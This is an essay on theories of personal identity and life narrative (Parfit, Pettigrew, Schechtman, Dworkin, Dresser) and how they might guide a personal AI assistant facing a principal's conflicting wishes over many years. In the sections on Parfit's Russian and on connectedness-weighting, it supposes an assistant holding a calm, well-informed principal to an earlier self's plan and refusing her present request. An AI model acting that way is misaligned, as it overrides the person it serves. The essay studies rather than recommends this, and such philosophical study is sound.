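# The life story as a basis for aligning an AI assistant to one person

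## Two accounts of the person an assistant serves

After ten years of working for one person, an AI assistant has a long history of instructions, and some of them conflict. For example, a woman's assistant might manage her calendar and her money. In the second year, she plays in a band and tells the assistant to save something each month until she can afford to make a record. In the sixth year, she has a small son and tells it to spend savings only on what will bring in a steady income. In the tenth year, she wants to leave her office job and train as a nurse. She has never cancelled an instruction, and her savings would now pay for the record or the training, but not both.

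Philosophers have worked on this kind of problem for about fifty years, mostly without AI assistants in mind. Two of their answers could guide an assistant. In the first answer, a person's life is a series of connected selves, and each self's wishes count for more the more closely it is connected to the self who is choosing. In the second, people make themselves who they are through the life story they live by, and only the wishes that belong to that story count.

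An assistant's principal is the person it acts for. Aligning an AI to one person means making it serve that person's goals and values rather than those of a group or an average user. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) say alignment is usually framed as a principal-agent problem, in which the system should consistently maximise the objective implicit in the user's intent or preference. They expect alignment to become far more personal as assistants with memory keep revising their model of each user.

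"Do what the person wants" is a sufficient instruction for booking a train, but over ten years a person's wants change, and the instruction doesn't specify which ones to follow. The simplest rule is to follow the latest wish. Much of the time that is right, since people are entitled to change their minds, but it fails when they are tempted. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew describes someone who at 1pm wants five minutes on social media, at 1:05 wants thirty, and at 1:31 wishes they had stopped at five. An assistant that always followed the latest wish would act on the 1:05 impulse, against what the person wanted both before and after. Always following the earlier wish is no better, because it would hold new parents to the plans they made when they were childless.

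The assistant could, and often should, ask the woman which of her wishes she endorses. But her answer is also a wish she holds at a particular time. Pettigrew makes this point against the proposal that people should settle conflicts among their preferences by consulting their preferences about preferences, because the two tend to change together. Someone who now prefers a childless life may also prefer to be a person with that preference, and parenthood would change both. If the assistant asks the woman in the tenth year, it learns what she endorses that year, but this doesn't settle whether her answer should decide what happens to eight years of savings.

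### Connected selves and their weights

The vocabulary of the first account comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. His *Later Selves and Moral Principles* (1973) starts from what he calls direct psychological relations, such as those between an experience and a later memory of it, between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and between different expressions of a lasting character trait. Psychological connectedness is the number and strength of these direct relations between a person at one time and the same person at another. Psychological continuity holds when a chain of direct relations joins the two times. Someone who cannot remember a certain day last year has no direct memory connection to that day, but still has continuity of memory if on every day since then they remembered the day before.

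The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) retells an eighteenth-century example by Thomas Reid that shows the difference. A retired general remembers capturing an enemy standard at forty, and at forty he remembered stealing apples at ten, but he has since forgotten the apples. In terms of memory, the general is continuous with the boy but not connected to him.

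As Parfit defines it, continuity either holds between two times or does not. It holds throughout an ordinary life, so it cannot help rank the woman's instructions. Connectedness, however, comes in degrees, and Parfit compares a person to a nation. Historians speak of Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial England because the links between those periods are of the same kind but differ in strength. People may likewise speak of "an earlier self" after a marked change of character or conviction.

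Parfit later argued, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), that what matters in survival is psychological continuity and connectedness, whether or not identity comes with them. He imagined a surgeon putting each half of one person's brain into a different body. Both survivors remember the old life and carry on its plans. They cannot both be the original person, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one over the other. Yet the original seems to have lost almost nothing that anyone wants from survival. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on this view, people may be justified in caring less about a much later self simply because they are less connected to it.

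Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, turned this into a rule for making decisions. He had spent more than a decade unsure whether to adopt a child, knowing that parenthood might change what he valued. His answer is to think of a person as something like a corporation, or the University of Bristol, which lasts while its members come and go. Whichever self exists now is the chief executive and decides on behalf of past, present and future members. The value of an option is then a weighted average:

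V(a) = w₁u₁(a) + w₂u₂(a) + … + wₙuₙ(a)

Here u₁(a) is how much the self at time 1 values the outcome of option a, and w₁ is that self's weight. The weights lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. When the outcome is uncertain, the chooser calculates this sum for each possible outcome, multiplies it by that outcome's probability, and adds the results. The chooser uses only the present self's probabilities. Pettigrew's reason is that members of a group have no complaint if the person deciding for them uses the best-informed beliefs available, but do have one if that person consults only their own values. Connectedness-weighting sets each self's weight by its connectedness to a chosen self, here the present one.

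Invented numbers show how much turns on the weights. Suppose the woman's three selves value the two uses of the money as follows.

| Self | Value of the record | Value of the training | Equal weights | Weights by connectedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second year | 10 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Sixth year | 2 | 5 | 1/3 | 0.3 |
| Tenth year | 3 | 7 | 1/3 | 0.6 |

With equal weights, the record scores 5 and the training 4, so the assistant should book a studio. Weighting by connectedness lowers the record's score to 3.4 and raises the training's to 5.7.

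Pettigrew widens the notion of connection beyond Parfit's 1973 list. Shared memories, beliefs and experiences raise a self's weight, as do shared values, at least those that bear on the decision, and sacrifices by one self that benefit another. His example of sacrifice is Blandine, who trained for years to be a musician, giving up time with her school friends to practise and study, then lost all interest in music and fell for particle physics. Her earlier studying won her the university place. Pettigrew compares her to a granddaughter who gives some weight to the wishes of a dead grandmother who went without for her sake. He thinks it reasonable for Blandine to do the same for her earlier selves. If the woman with the savings skipped holidays in her twenties to build them up, her second-year self has a similar claim. Raising that self's weight from 0.1 to a little over a quarter, while keeping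 the other two in proportion, is enough for the record to win. Pettigrew writes that each kind of connection might partly determine a weight, but he doesn't say how to weigh a skipped holiday against a shared conviction, which an assistant would need to know.

He has a good argument against weighting all selves equally. People's values tend to drift towards those of their job or society, so under equal weights the best choice is often whichever life one's values will adapt to most happily. Aneri, another of his characters, is choosing between the police and a conservation job. She would dislike police work now (value 2, against 6 for conservation), but she would come to love it (18). She should join the police if her future police self gets a weight above (6 − 2)/(18 − 2) = 1/4, and equal weights across a past, a present and a future self give it 1/3. Setting weights by closeness of values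 avoids this result, because a future self counts for less the more its values diverge from her present ones.

The rule can also favor a different option when the same choice is described in more detail, a problem Pettigrew discusses at length. Suppose he values adopting a child called Sophie at 2, now and at every later time, and not adopting at 1, so adopting scores higher. A finer description separates the case where Sophie turns out an introvert from the case where she turns out an extrovert. Five years on, he will value whichever temperament he then thinks more likely at 6 and the other at −10, which still averages 2 by his beliefs at that time. But the rule combines later values with present beliefs, and with equal weights the finer description gives adopting a score of 0, below not adopting. Pettigrew accepts that his rule has this problem and argues that it can be solved. The problem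 is especially relevant to assistants because the software usually draws up the list of options and outcomes. Two assistants with the same weights and the same facts could recommend opposite things to the same woman because one of them had split "train as a nurse" into more cases.

Some mathematical models of assistants already use something close to Pettigrew's sum, but they weight past values by recency instead of connectedness. Tomašev and colleagues cite his proposal as part of the case against freezing people's preferences. In their simulation, the assistant's estimate of its user's values moves a fixed fraction λ of the way towards the user's current values at each step. The values from k steps before the latest therefore have a weight of λ(1 − λ)ᵏ. If λ is one half, the latest values have a weight of a half, those before them a quarter, and those before that an eighth. Recency approximates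 connectedness reasonably well when a person's values change steadily. It fails for someone who returns at fifty to what they cared about at twenty, because it gives the least weight to the self they are now closest to.

### The story that makes a wish one's own

The American philosopher Marya Schechtman thinks the debate Parfit joined had concentrated on the wrong question. The publisher's account of Schechtman's *The Constitution of Selves* (first published in 1996) notes that an amnesia victim and a confused adolescent may both ask "Who am I?" but mean different things. The amnesiac wants to know which human history is theirs. This is the reidentification question: is this the same person as that one? The adolescent already knows which history is theirs, but wants to know which beliefs, desires and traits are really theirs. Schechtman calls this the characterization question: which traits,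 actions and experiences are this person's?

Philosophers usually want a theory of personal identity to make sense of four practical concerns: survival, moral responsibility, self-interested concern for one's own future, and compensation. In *Moral Selves, Basic Persons, and Selfhood as a Narrative*, an interview with the Finnish magazine niin & näin, Schechtman recalls that Parfit conceded psychological continuity may not be enough to justify these practices. He held that no other theory does better, and concluded that people should consider revising the practices. Schechtman offers her own view as a theory that does better. She argues that all four concerns depend on whether something is a person's own in the adolescent's sense. People fear an expected pain because they fit it into the life they are already living. They take a special interest in their future because they are extending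 that life into it, and a later benefit makes up for an earlier burden when both have a place in the same life. People are most fully responsible for an act when it comes from the centre of their character, and less so when they did it under hypnosis.

On Schechtman's narrative self-constitution view, a person's traits, actions and experiences are their own by being part of a self-narrative, the story through which the person understands their past, present and expected future as one life. The story can be told or implicit. Hardly anyone recites it, and the view does not require them to, since the narrative can operate in the background. Schechtman told niin & näin that when she sits down at a computer to answer an interviewer's questions, she brings a background sense of being a philosopher at a certain stage of a career, doing something with a particular point and possible consequences.

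She contrasts it with Parfit's chains of connection in two respects that matter for an assistant. First, links in a chain all contribute in basically the same way, whereas events in a life differ in importance, and sometimes their importance shows only later, as when stopping for coffee leads to meeting a future spouse. Second, an event in a story gets its character from the whole story. The woman's band years may be what she did before she grew up, or they may be work she broke off to raise a child, and her memories of them could be equally vivid either way. In the first story, her instruction to save for a record is left over from a past she has outgrown, while in the second it is among the most important things she ever told her assistant. A defender of weights can fairly answer that the second story involves an intention she still holds, and that an intention is one of Parfit's direct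 links. But somebody still has to say how much this link counts compared with hundreds of others, and it is hard to see how to do that without asking what part music plays in her life.

People tell false and flattering stories about themselves, so Schechtman adds two limits on what a self-narrative can make true. *Narrative Integration, Fragmented Selves, and Autonomy* (Mackenzie and Poltera, 2010) sets them out in her own wording. The reality constraint requires the story to fit the basic facts about the world and the person. Delusions fail it, and so do stories that rest on gross factual error or that no contrary evidence can change. People can still disagree about how to interpret the facts of a life. The articulation constraint requires a person to be able to explain parts of the story when asked: why they act, believe and feel as they do. Schechtman's example is a man who behaves with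 plain hostility towards his brother without realising it. The hostility belongs to his story because it explains what he does, but it is less fully his than the parts he can explain.

An assistant could apply both limits. It can check a principal's claim that she "never really cared about the band" against her bank statements and old messages. It can also ask her why she wants to be a nurse, and give more weight to an order she can explain than to a run of two-in-the-morning purchases she can't. But critics think the limits are too strict, and their examples should make a designer careful. Mackenzie and Poltera discuss the memoir of Elyn Saks, a professor with schizophrenia who at times believed she had killed thousands of people with her thoughts. No one should act on that false belief, but Saks could give an accurate account of herself only once it included the fact that she has such delusions.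 An assistant that deleted every unreal episode would lose something true about her. Plantikow (2008), in *Surviving Personal Identity Theory*, objects that Schechtman treats reality as self-evident, when it takes work to interpret what a person's words and experiences mean. On the articulation constraint, Mackenzie and Poltera argue that the man's hostility is central to who he is whether or not he notices it, but that he lacks autonomy with respect to it. If they are right, a principal's silence about a wish is weak evidence that the wish is not hers.

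Bayne (2000), reviewing *The Constitution of Selves*, made the more basic complaint that he could not settle what the characterization question was. At times it seemed to be about the difference between acting in and out of character. Yet Schechtman also allows that someone may live a whole life in denial of who they are, and gives Nora in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* as the example. Bayne asks what a person's character is if every one of their acts can be out of character. An assistant that learns its principal from her behaviour cannot answer this, and even with excellent data it would have been wrong about who Nora was.

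Schechtman's view is also only an account of what makes a trait or an action someone's own. The claim that an assistant ought to serve a person's story needs a separate reason, for instance that serving people means serving what is really theirs. Even then, the view can show that the wish to make a record and the wish to nurse both belong to the woman without settling which one the savings should go toward. Pettigrew's sum always yields a choice once someone supplies the numbers, but a story yields one only when it has a direction that one use of the savings would continue and the other would break off.

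Two older writers shaped the idea. In *After Virtue* (1981), Alasdair MacIntyre argued that an action makes sense only as an episode in a history, and that the unity of a life is the unity of a story in search of what is good. He thought people are at most co-authors of their stories, since they start in circumstances they did not create and play parts in other people's stories. In *Oneself as Another* (1990), Paul Ricoeur distinguished the sameness of a thing that does not change, such as a settled character, from the constancy of someone who keeps a promise although their feelings have changed. He held that narrative joins the two. An assistant's designer can learn from MacIntyre that the principal was never the only author of their life story. Ricoeur gives a reason why an old commitment can bind the principal even without much psychological connectedness to the self who made it.

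Schechtman has since narrowed the role of the life story. In *Staying Alive* (2014) she distinguishes the moral self, who can answer for the past and plan for the future, from the basic person, who is a biological, psychological and social being. A baby is already a basic person, because families name babies, sing to them and draw them into a human way of living, and a person with dementia remains one. Someone stays the same basic person over time by living the same life. On this person-life view, as she told niin & näin, only moral selves need to be able to narrate, and moral selfhood comes in degrees. A principal who can no longer keep track of her story is therefore still the same person and still the one the assistant works for, but she has lost part of what determines, on the 1996 view, which wishes are hers.

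### The objection that a story needs a person first

A life story seems to require a person who already persists through the experiences it brings together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this dependence perhaps the most serious worry about the narrative view, and DeGrazia, who defends a form of the view, admits it. Bayne makes the same point about the four practical concerns. For example, hypnosis may excuse someone for an act only if they did it, and whether they did it is a question of reidentification.

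The natural reply is that an assistant usually knows whom it serves. Galen Strawson, in *Is R2-D2 a person?*, a review of *Staying Alive*, remarks that being the same living human animal, with the same passport and DNA, is enough for the passport office. A login, a voice and a bank account are likewise enough for an assistant to identify its user. In the woman's case, nobody doubts that one human being gave all three instructions, but the assistant doesn't know which wishes are hers in the fuller sense, which is the question Schechtman set out to answer. Bayne himself suggests a sympathetic reading along these lines, on which reidentification is necessary but not enough.

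The reply holds up well as a defence against the rival account, because weighting also needs reidentification, so the objection counts against weights as much as it does against stories. Pettigrew's sum covers the selves of one enduring person, and before anyone can assign a weight to the second-year self, they must know that this woman, and not her sister, wanted to make a record.

In practice, the reply fails whenever the assistant doesn't correctly identify who is using it. Suppose the woman's husband uses her login for a year and tells the assistant, speaking for himself, that he is finished with music. The record now mixes two people's wishes, and any story the assistant infers from it is not an accurate account of either person. To fix this, the assistant has to establish who was typing. Checking the story for coherence won't help, because "she gave up the band when the boy was born"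 is coherent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a related, deeper worry that if facts can correct a life story, the events of that life must already cohere without it, and the story looks like a gloss added afterwards. But an assistant with complete records still needs the story, because the records leave open some questions it has to act on. They show that the woman saved for eight years and has not played in public for five, but not whether she gave music up or put it off. Schechtman's reality constraint rules out the claim that she never played, but permits both of these readings. An assistant that releases the money for training acts as though one of them were true, whether or not anyone has asked her.

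A login can show that the user is the same human being as before, but Parfit would deny that it follows that they are the same principal in the sense that matters. He imagined a young Russian nobleman who asks his wife to hold him to his socialist ideals after he has lost them. She would have no doubt that he was the same man, but she would still have to decide whether to follow his earlier or later wishes.

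## Parfit's nineteenth-century Russian

Parfit introduced the young Russian in a 1973 paper. The Russian expects to inherit vast estates in a few years and intends to give the land to the peasants. He foresees that his ideals may fade, so he takes two precautions. He signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he makes her promise to refuse consent if he ever asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband "only as his later self".

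His ideals do fade. In middle age he asks his wife to revoke the document and tells her he releases her from her promise.

Most people believe that whoever received a promise can cancel it, whatever it was about, as long as they are of sound mind. If the wife still refuses, she needs a reason why her husband's release doesn't count, such as that his judgment is clouded. Parfit gives the example of a smoker who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend can ignore the begging without supposing that a different person is doing it, because addiction clouds judgment. Extreme pain can do the same, as can the kind of temptation Odysseus faced at the mast. Pettigrew's user, who wants only five minutes on social media but then wants more when they are up, is like the smoker. The Russian's case is different because Parfit stipulates that the wife has no such doubts about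 her husband's judgment.

Another reason, Parfit suggests, is that the wife made her promise to the young man, who is no longer there to release her. She might feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that agreeing to the request would betray the man she married. Her position would resemble that of someone who promised a friend, now dead, to help his children. In an endnote, Parfit imagines the wife asking herself whether she loves her husband. The question baffles her until she realises that she loves his earlier self.

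Parfit doesn't deny that the husband and the young man are, in the ordinary sense, one person, and he says only that the wife "might" regard herself as bound. He also assumes, without defending it, that when a morally important fact holds to a lesser degree, people can more plausibly give it less importance. On that assumption, if the husband is only weakly connected to the young man, the husband has less standing to cancel what the young man was owed. The argument needs to be a good one, because a designer who accepted it would have grounds for building an assistant that refuses a calm, well-informed principal.

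### Beck's criticism

Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts Parfit's principles for the sake of argument and tries to show that they don't lead to Parfit's conclusion. Parfit thinks that nobody can bind another person by a promise, and he extends this to selves. A man can promise to help his wife and all her later selves, but if he promises that he and all his own later selves will help her, he plausibly binds only his present self. In the story, though, the young man signs away land that the older man will inherit. Beck argues that if the older man is too different from the young one to release the wife from her promise, then the young man had no right to dispose of the older man's inheritance.

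A defender of Parfit could reply that the document is a legal instrument, not a promise, and that people often decide in advance what will happen to property, as in a will. But a will gives away what its author owns. The young Russian doesn't own any estates yet, and if he will cease to exist when he loses his ideals, he may never own them. Beck is more convincing on this point. The woman saving for a record has a stronger case than the Russian, since her earlier self earned at least some of the money she set aside.

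The wife has changed too. Beck supposes that about twenty years have passed, and recalls Parfit's remark that he could remember very little of his own life twenty years earlier. If weak connectedness makes promises less binding, the wife's promise is less binding too. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories, traits and projects. The wife made her promise to the whole man, so he keeps some right to release her, just as she keeps some obligation. Whether the two cancel out is, in Beck's words, "anybody's guess". He adds that the marriage itself rests on an old promise, which ends when a spouse dies. If losing one's ideals is like dying, the woman is the young man's widow and can no longer give the consent that the document requires from his wife.

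In his story, Parfit applies the language of successive selves only to the husband, and only in connection with his wife's promise to him, and describes the rest of the couple's life in ordinary terms. Anyone who builds the idea into software has to decide how far to apply it. An assistant that applied it to the husband's gift would need a reason not to apply it to his mortgage.

Beck's point about the wife's own change matters less for an assistant, because a company can copy a stored instruction unchanged to a new model, although that model may interpret it differently. His point about how much the husband still shares with his younger self also applies to an assistant. Connectedness-weighting seems to offer a way to deal with it, since it assigns a number to what Beck could only guess.

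### The sum from each end

Suppose an assistant takes the wife's place and holds the power to consent. The young self values the gift at +10, the older self values it at −6, and both value keeping the land at 0. Connectedness between them is 0.3. The self from whom the assistant measures counts in full, and the other counts for 0.3. (Pettigrew's formula has weights that add up to 1. Dividing both totals below by 1.3 would achieve this, and would leave their signs unchanged.)

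| Measured from | Young self's part | Older self's part | Total for the gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The older self | 0.3 × 10 = 3 | −6 | −3 |
| The younger self | 10 | 0.3 × −6 = −1.8 | +8.2 |

The choice of reference self decides the result.

Pettigrew does make that choice, by letting whichever self exists now decide. When the request comes, that is the older man. But the young man was the present self when he signed, so the same rule supports both the signing and the older man's attempt to undo it. The assistant would still need to know whether people may bind their later selves, and the sum doesn't settle that.

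If the assistant weights both selves equally, it doesn't have to pick one. *Prudence and Authenticity* (2003) describes prudence, as philosophers traditionally conceive it, as equal concern for all parts of one's life. It discusses people much like the Russian, who are radical in youth but care more about comfort and security in middle age. With equal weights, the gift scores 10 − 6 = +4, and the peasants get the land. But middle age usually lasts longer than youthful radicalism. If the assistant counts middle age as two selves, each of whom values the gift at −6, the total falls to −2.

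The sum measured from the older man gives a stranger result. The gift comes out ahead once connectedness passes 0.6, because 0.6 × 10 offsets his −6. So the closer he has stayed to the young man, the stronger the case for giving away his land against his present wishes. If he has changed completely, he can keep it. The wife in Parfit's example reasons the other way and feels most firmly bound when nothing remains of the man she married. Though the two approaches share a vocabulary, weighting is about how far an absent self's wishes should influence the present one, while the wife wants to know who is entitled to release her from her promise.

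People's reactions to the case also depend on the direction of the change, not just its amount. In *Personal identity and the Phineas Gage effect*, Tobia (2015) gave 140 people either Parfit's original or a reversed version, in which a young anti-socialist arranges to keep the land from the peasants and later wants to give it to them. Participants then placed themselves between two imaginary disputants on a scale from 1 (the old Russian is the same person as the young one and can release his wife) to 7 (he is someone else and cannot). The average was 3.63 for the original and 2.85 for the reversed version.

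The average answer in each version fell on the "same person" side of the midpoint, so the typical participant did not share the wife's view. But participants were more willing to let the husband release her when he had become more generous, although he had changed his mind just as completely in both versions. The question tied identity to release, so the result can't show whether participants were responding to one or the other. Tobia found a similar gap with a story that involved no promise, about a railway worker who becomes cruel or kind after an iron spike goes through his head.

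Tobia argues that if the direction of a change has nothing to do with identity, then intuitions about such cases are poor evidence about identity. A designer who agrees with the wife may do so only because they want the peasants to have the land. If direction does matter, an assistant would have to judge whether its principal had become a better or worse person before it knew whose instructions to follow, and few principals would agree to that.

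### Two ways to lose an ideal

In a 2004 paper, Schechtman argued against accounts like Parfit's by considering different ways the Russian's ideals could have faded. Beck's *Going Narrative* sets out Schechtman's argument before attacking it. Schechtman thinks that in Parfit's version, wealth corrupts the man and his old ideals lose all their force for him. She then imagines other routes to the same request. He might learn that his comrades are corrupt, or that the peasants would use the land in a way that prolonged their own subjugation. Or he might come to see his socialism as a decent but naive response to real injustice. In these versions he still has sympathy for his old values and feels their pull, even though other considerations now outweigh them. Schechtman calls this relation to one's past empathic access. She holds that a man who has it has developed, while the corrupted man has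 lost himself.

Empathic access was not part of Schechtman's original theory. She introduced it in *Empathic access* (2001), where she argued that psychological continuity theories and narrative theories had both overlooked it. But it fits the narrative view well, because it helps explain how one life can contain a reversal. The man who revised his ideals can explain the change in a way the young man would have understood, even if he rejected it. In that explanation, his concern for the peasants lasts throughout his life and only his plan for helping them changes, whereas the man who grew comfortable has dropped both.

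A single weight might not reflect any of this. The two older men remember their youth equally well, have abandoned the same intention, and both value the gift at −6. An assistant could reasonably assign each a connectedness of 0.3 and would then treat them alike.

Defenders of weights have a good reply when the man has learned new facts. Pettigrew's rule uses the present self's beliefs, so the assistant can ask what the young man would have wanted if those beliefs were true. Suppose he valued land that frees the peasants at +10 and land that keeps them down at −10, and the older man thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that it will keep them down. By the young man's own values, the gift is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6. The total is −7.8 whichever self the assistant measures from, so the assistant can release the land without consulting a story.

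That reply doesn't help when the facts are the same and the man's values have shifted, as when he comes to think socialism naive. The defender might say that he still holds his old values in a weaker form, so his connectedness to the young man is higher, perhaps 0.7. Measured from the older man, the gift then scores 7 − 6 = +1, and the assistant should refuse to revoke the document. The assistant would hold this thoughtful man to a plan he had good reasons to abandon, but let the man who got used to money, whose connectedness is 0.3, take back his estate. This happens because the young man's wish for the gift is fixed in the sum, and greater connectedness only gives it more weight. On the narrative view, the young man's concern can continue in the older man without the plan he attached to it.

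One could fix the sum by making the weight depend on what caused the change, so that the older man's objection counts for less if comfort produced it. Someone would then have to work out whether comfort or argument changed a real person's mind. That requires an account of how one thing led to another, and a story consists mostly of such an account.

Beck doubts that empathic access marks the difference between growing and losing oneself. He cringes at things he did at sixteen. He couldn't cringe unless he saw those actions as his own, yet he has no sympathy with the values behind them. He also complains that Schechtman offers "the statement of a theory disguised as an argument", because she relies on how a character in a story might reasonably respond.

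The cringe is a good counterexample to the view that sympathy decides whether a past is one's own. An assistant that relied on how warmly the older man talked about his youth would misjudge anyone embarrassed by theirs. The cringe is a weaker objection to the contrast between the two Russians, because Beck can presumably explain why he no longer admires what he did at sixteen, while the comfortable Russian may have no such explanation. The assistant would do better to ask the older man why he changed than how he feels about his younger self.

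### The time of telling

The older man will probably answer that he grew up. He may well say and believe this whichever history is true, since someone who drifts into comfort can pick up reasons along the way. The young man had called the same change corruption before it happened, and Parfit's later wording favors his view. In the 1973 text, the young man asks his wife to see her husband as a "later self", but the 1984 text, which Beck quotes, has "corrupted later self". Tobia's participants read the word "corrupted" in both versions of the story.

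Schechtman's two constraints rule out some answers. If the older man says that years of reading led him away from socialism, but his letters express no doubts until he had lived on the estate for three years, the facts count against his account. It also counts against him if he can't explain his change of mind at all. But if he is articulate and remembers accurately, he would meet both constraints, and so would the young man. They could agree on every date and letter and still disagree about whether the events corrupted or educated him.

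Camp (2024), in *Stories and Selves*, explains why further facts might not settle this. She argues that a story differs from a list of events because its ending determines which earlier events belong in it, how to describe them and what they contributed, a feature she calls retrospective necessity. Readers can interpret a novel's opening chapters provisionally because they trust the novelist to have planned an ending that will give those chapters a point. People in the middle of their lives can't rely on such an ending unless they believe in fate or a divine author, so they can only guess what a present event will turn out to have meant. Camp concludes that if a self is the main character of a lifelong story, then who someone is now depends on an ending that hasn't happened.

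The meaning of the Russian's signature depends on when his story ends. If it ends on the day he signs, the signature is the act that defines him. If it ends on the day he asks for the land back, the signature is a young man's excess that he has outgrown. If he lives to seventy, sees how the peasants fare, and bitterly regrets having asked, the signature is the best thing he ever did and his middle age was a lapse. The facts of the day he signed are the same in every version. An assistant that follows his life story must therefore choose a time from which to tell it, much as an assistant that uses weights must choose a reference self.

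Camp also thinks life stories guide action badly for this reason. They can recommend something specific only by treating one ending as settled, which hides the other paths that are still open. She warns that an assumed story can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. This risk would be especially high for the Russian's assistant, because its answer helps bring about one of the endings. If it refuses to revoke the document, he becomes a man who gave away his estates, whatever he now thinks of the idea.

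Her target is a strong form of the narrative view, on which a self needs an overarching story of a whole life. Schechtman's 1996 book can be read that way, since it describes a person's life as having the form of a conventional, linear narrative. Her later work suggests a weaker view. In the interview with niin & näin, she discusses comparing personal identity to a piece of music, a structure that unfolds in time. A listener can hear that a passage is tense or restful before the piece ends. The Russian's wife can likewise see something of where his life is going before he dies, so the story can guide decisions in the middle of a life. But the comparison doesn't settle which of the two tellings is right, because later events can change how an earlier part of a life looks, just as a passage that first sounds like a resolution can later sound like an interruption.

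Replacing stories with descriptions that are true at a single time, which Camp recommends for some purposes, is not enough either. "Socialist" was true of the young man when he signed, whatever happened afterwards, and "landowner" is true of his older self. The assistant would have two accurate labels, but the young man and his older self would still disagree.

One practical argument favors telling the story from the time of the request. Korsgaard argues in *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* that even if Parfit is right that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time, people have practical reasons to regard themselves as one continuing agent. Only the older Russian can still act, answer questions and live with the result. The assistant can put the young man's reasons to him in the young man's own words, and see whether he can answer them in his account of growing up. If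 he can, the later telling has taken account of the earlier one, and there is less reason to think that consent would betray anyone.

The young man would object that he foresaw this conversation and asked for the promise because he expected his older self to be persuasive. His objection is much weaker if the older man can explain what changed. A person who signs a directive and later develops dementia may no longer be able to take part in such a conversation.

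## A written directive and a person with dementia

The best-known person in the debate about such directives is Margo, a woman in her fifties with Alzheimer's disease. Andrew Firlik, a medical student who visited her regularly, described her in a medical journal in 1991. She told him she enjoyed reading mysteries, but her place in the book jumped around from day to day. In every art class she painted the same picture of circles in soft colours. Firlik thought she was one of the happiest people he had known.

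In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo's case and imagined that years earlier, when she was well, she had signed an instruction that if she ever developed Alzheimer's, doctors should not treat her for any other life-threatening illness. Suppose she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* sets out the law's standard order for such decisions. If the patient left a directive, doctors follow it. If not, whoever decides for the patient makes a substituted judgment, working out what the patient would choose if they still could. If there is too little evidence for that, they ask what would be best for the patient. Lawyers first developed directives and substituted judgment for people who had lost consciousness and so had no new interests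 that could conflict with their old wishes. Margo does have new interests, since she likes her painting and her books and can go on enjoying them only if she lives.

### Dworkin's two kinds of interest

Dworkin argued that doctors should respect the document and let Margo die. He distinguished two kinds of interest. Experiential interests concern how life feels, such as enjoying a meal or not being bored. They lapse when the person can no longer enjoy the thing, so giving a grown woman the doll she longed for at six does not benefit her. Critical interests concern how a person's life goes as a whole, and in particular whether the things they care about become real, even if they never experience them. A sailor who loves his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and a friend who maintains it after his death does so for his sake.

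Margo's pleasure in painting is an experiential interest, and her wish not to end her life in dementia is a critical one. Dworkin held that this wish is still hers although she no longer understands it. He thought the interests people define for themselves while they are autonomous remain their most important ones for as long as they live. He therefore saw Margo as one person whose critical interest is more important than her experiential one, while others saw a conflict between two Margos.

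Dworkin thought a person's earlier wishes should govern only when the person can no longer act from "genuine preference or character or conviction or a sense of self" in any part of life. Someone who can't follow a complicated medical choice may still decide perfectly well about simpler things.

This is close to Schechtman's 1996 view. Margo objects to dementia as the last part of her particular life, not because it will hurt, and she could only do so by thinking of that life as a whole. The two views still differ, since the sailor can care about his boat without fitting it into any story. But when the wish concerns how a life should end, a critical interest and a self-narrative support the same instruction. Margo could author her own story when she signed the directive, but with dementia she no longer can.

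### The patient in front of the doctor

The American legal scholar Rebecca Dresser had criticised this way of deciding in 1986, and she replied to Dworkin directly in 1995. She points out that a treatment decision can affect only the present and the future. Margo's past wishes may go unfulfilled, which is a pity, but giving or withholding antibiotics does not change the years in which she held those wishes. Doctors can still affect how things go for the patient they are treating.

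Dworkin answers with the example of the sailor's boat. His reasoning works there, but it is less comfortable to apply to Margo, because following her directive would lead to her death, whereas saving the boat doesn't require anyone to die.

Dresser's other argument uses the psychological theory of identity that Parfit made famous. If dementia breaks enough of the psychological connections between the woman who signed and the woman with pneumonia, they may no longer be the same individual, and one individual has no authority to refuse another's antibiotics. Many people find it hard to believe that Alzheimer's replaces one individual with another. In the philosopher Jeff McMahan's more moderate version, Margo survives, but the special concern people have for their own past and future should weaken as those connections do. The signer's interests then carry over to the patient only weakly, much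 as if they were someone else's.

McMahan's version applies connectedness-weighting to a hospital patient and has the same problem as the Russian's assistant. If the two Margos are only weakly connected, the sum favors treatment from the present Margo's standpoint and refusal from the younger Margo's. Pettigrew would let the present self decide, but the present Margo can't compare treatments or estimate her chances of recovery. Someone else has to do the sum, and Pettigrew's rule doesn't specify whose standpoint they should take.

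McMahan sides with the younger Margo if the present one has lost so much that she no longer counts as a person. He argues that the earlier self was rational and autonomous and belonged to the longer, more unified part of the life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he also relies on a controversial claim, that someone with severe dementia has no strong interest in continuing to live. Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock reach a similar result even if the signer has ceased to exist. They think she keeps "something like a property right" over the nonperson who succeeds her, presumably as people have some say over their own corpses, though Margo, unlike a corpse, still enjoys her art class.

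David DeGrazia tried to use the life story to restore the link that McMahan weakens between the younger Margo and the woman with dementia. He argued that if the younger Margo saw that woman as a true stage in her own story, strong concern for the later woman would be appropriate despite the broken connections. Jaworska, who wrote the encyclopedia's entry, objects that people can't acquire a rational concern for someone merely by including that person in their own story.

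DeGrazia's proposal also raises a problem for Dworkin's side. Some people refuse treatment in advance because they think "that won't be me any more", and others because they think "that will be me, and I would hate to end like that". Only the second group has made the later patient part of their story, as DeGrazia's test requires. The first group regards her as someone else, so it is odd for them to claim the right to decide whether she lives. An assistant that helps someone draw up a directive could ask which reason is theirs.

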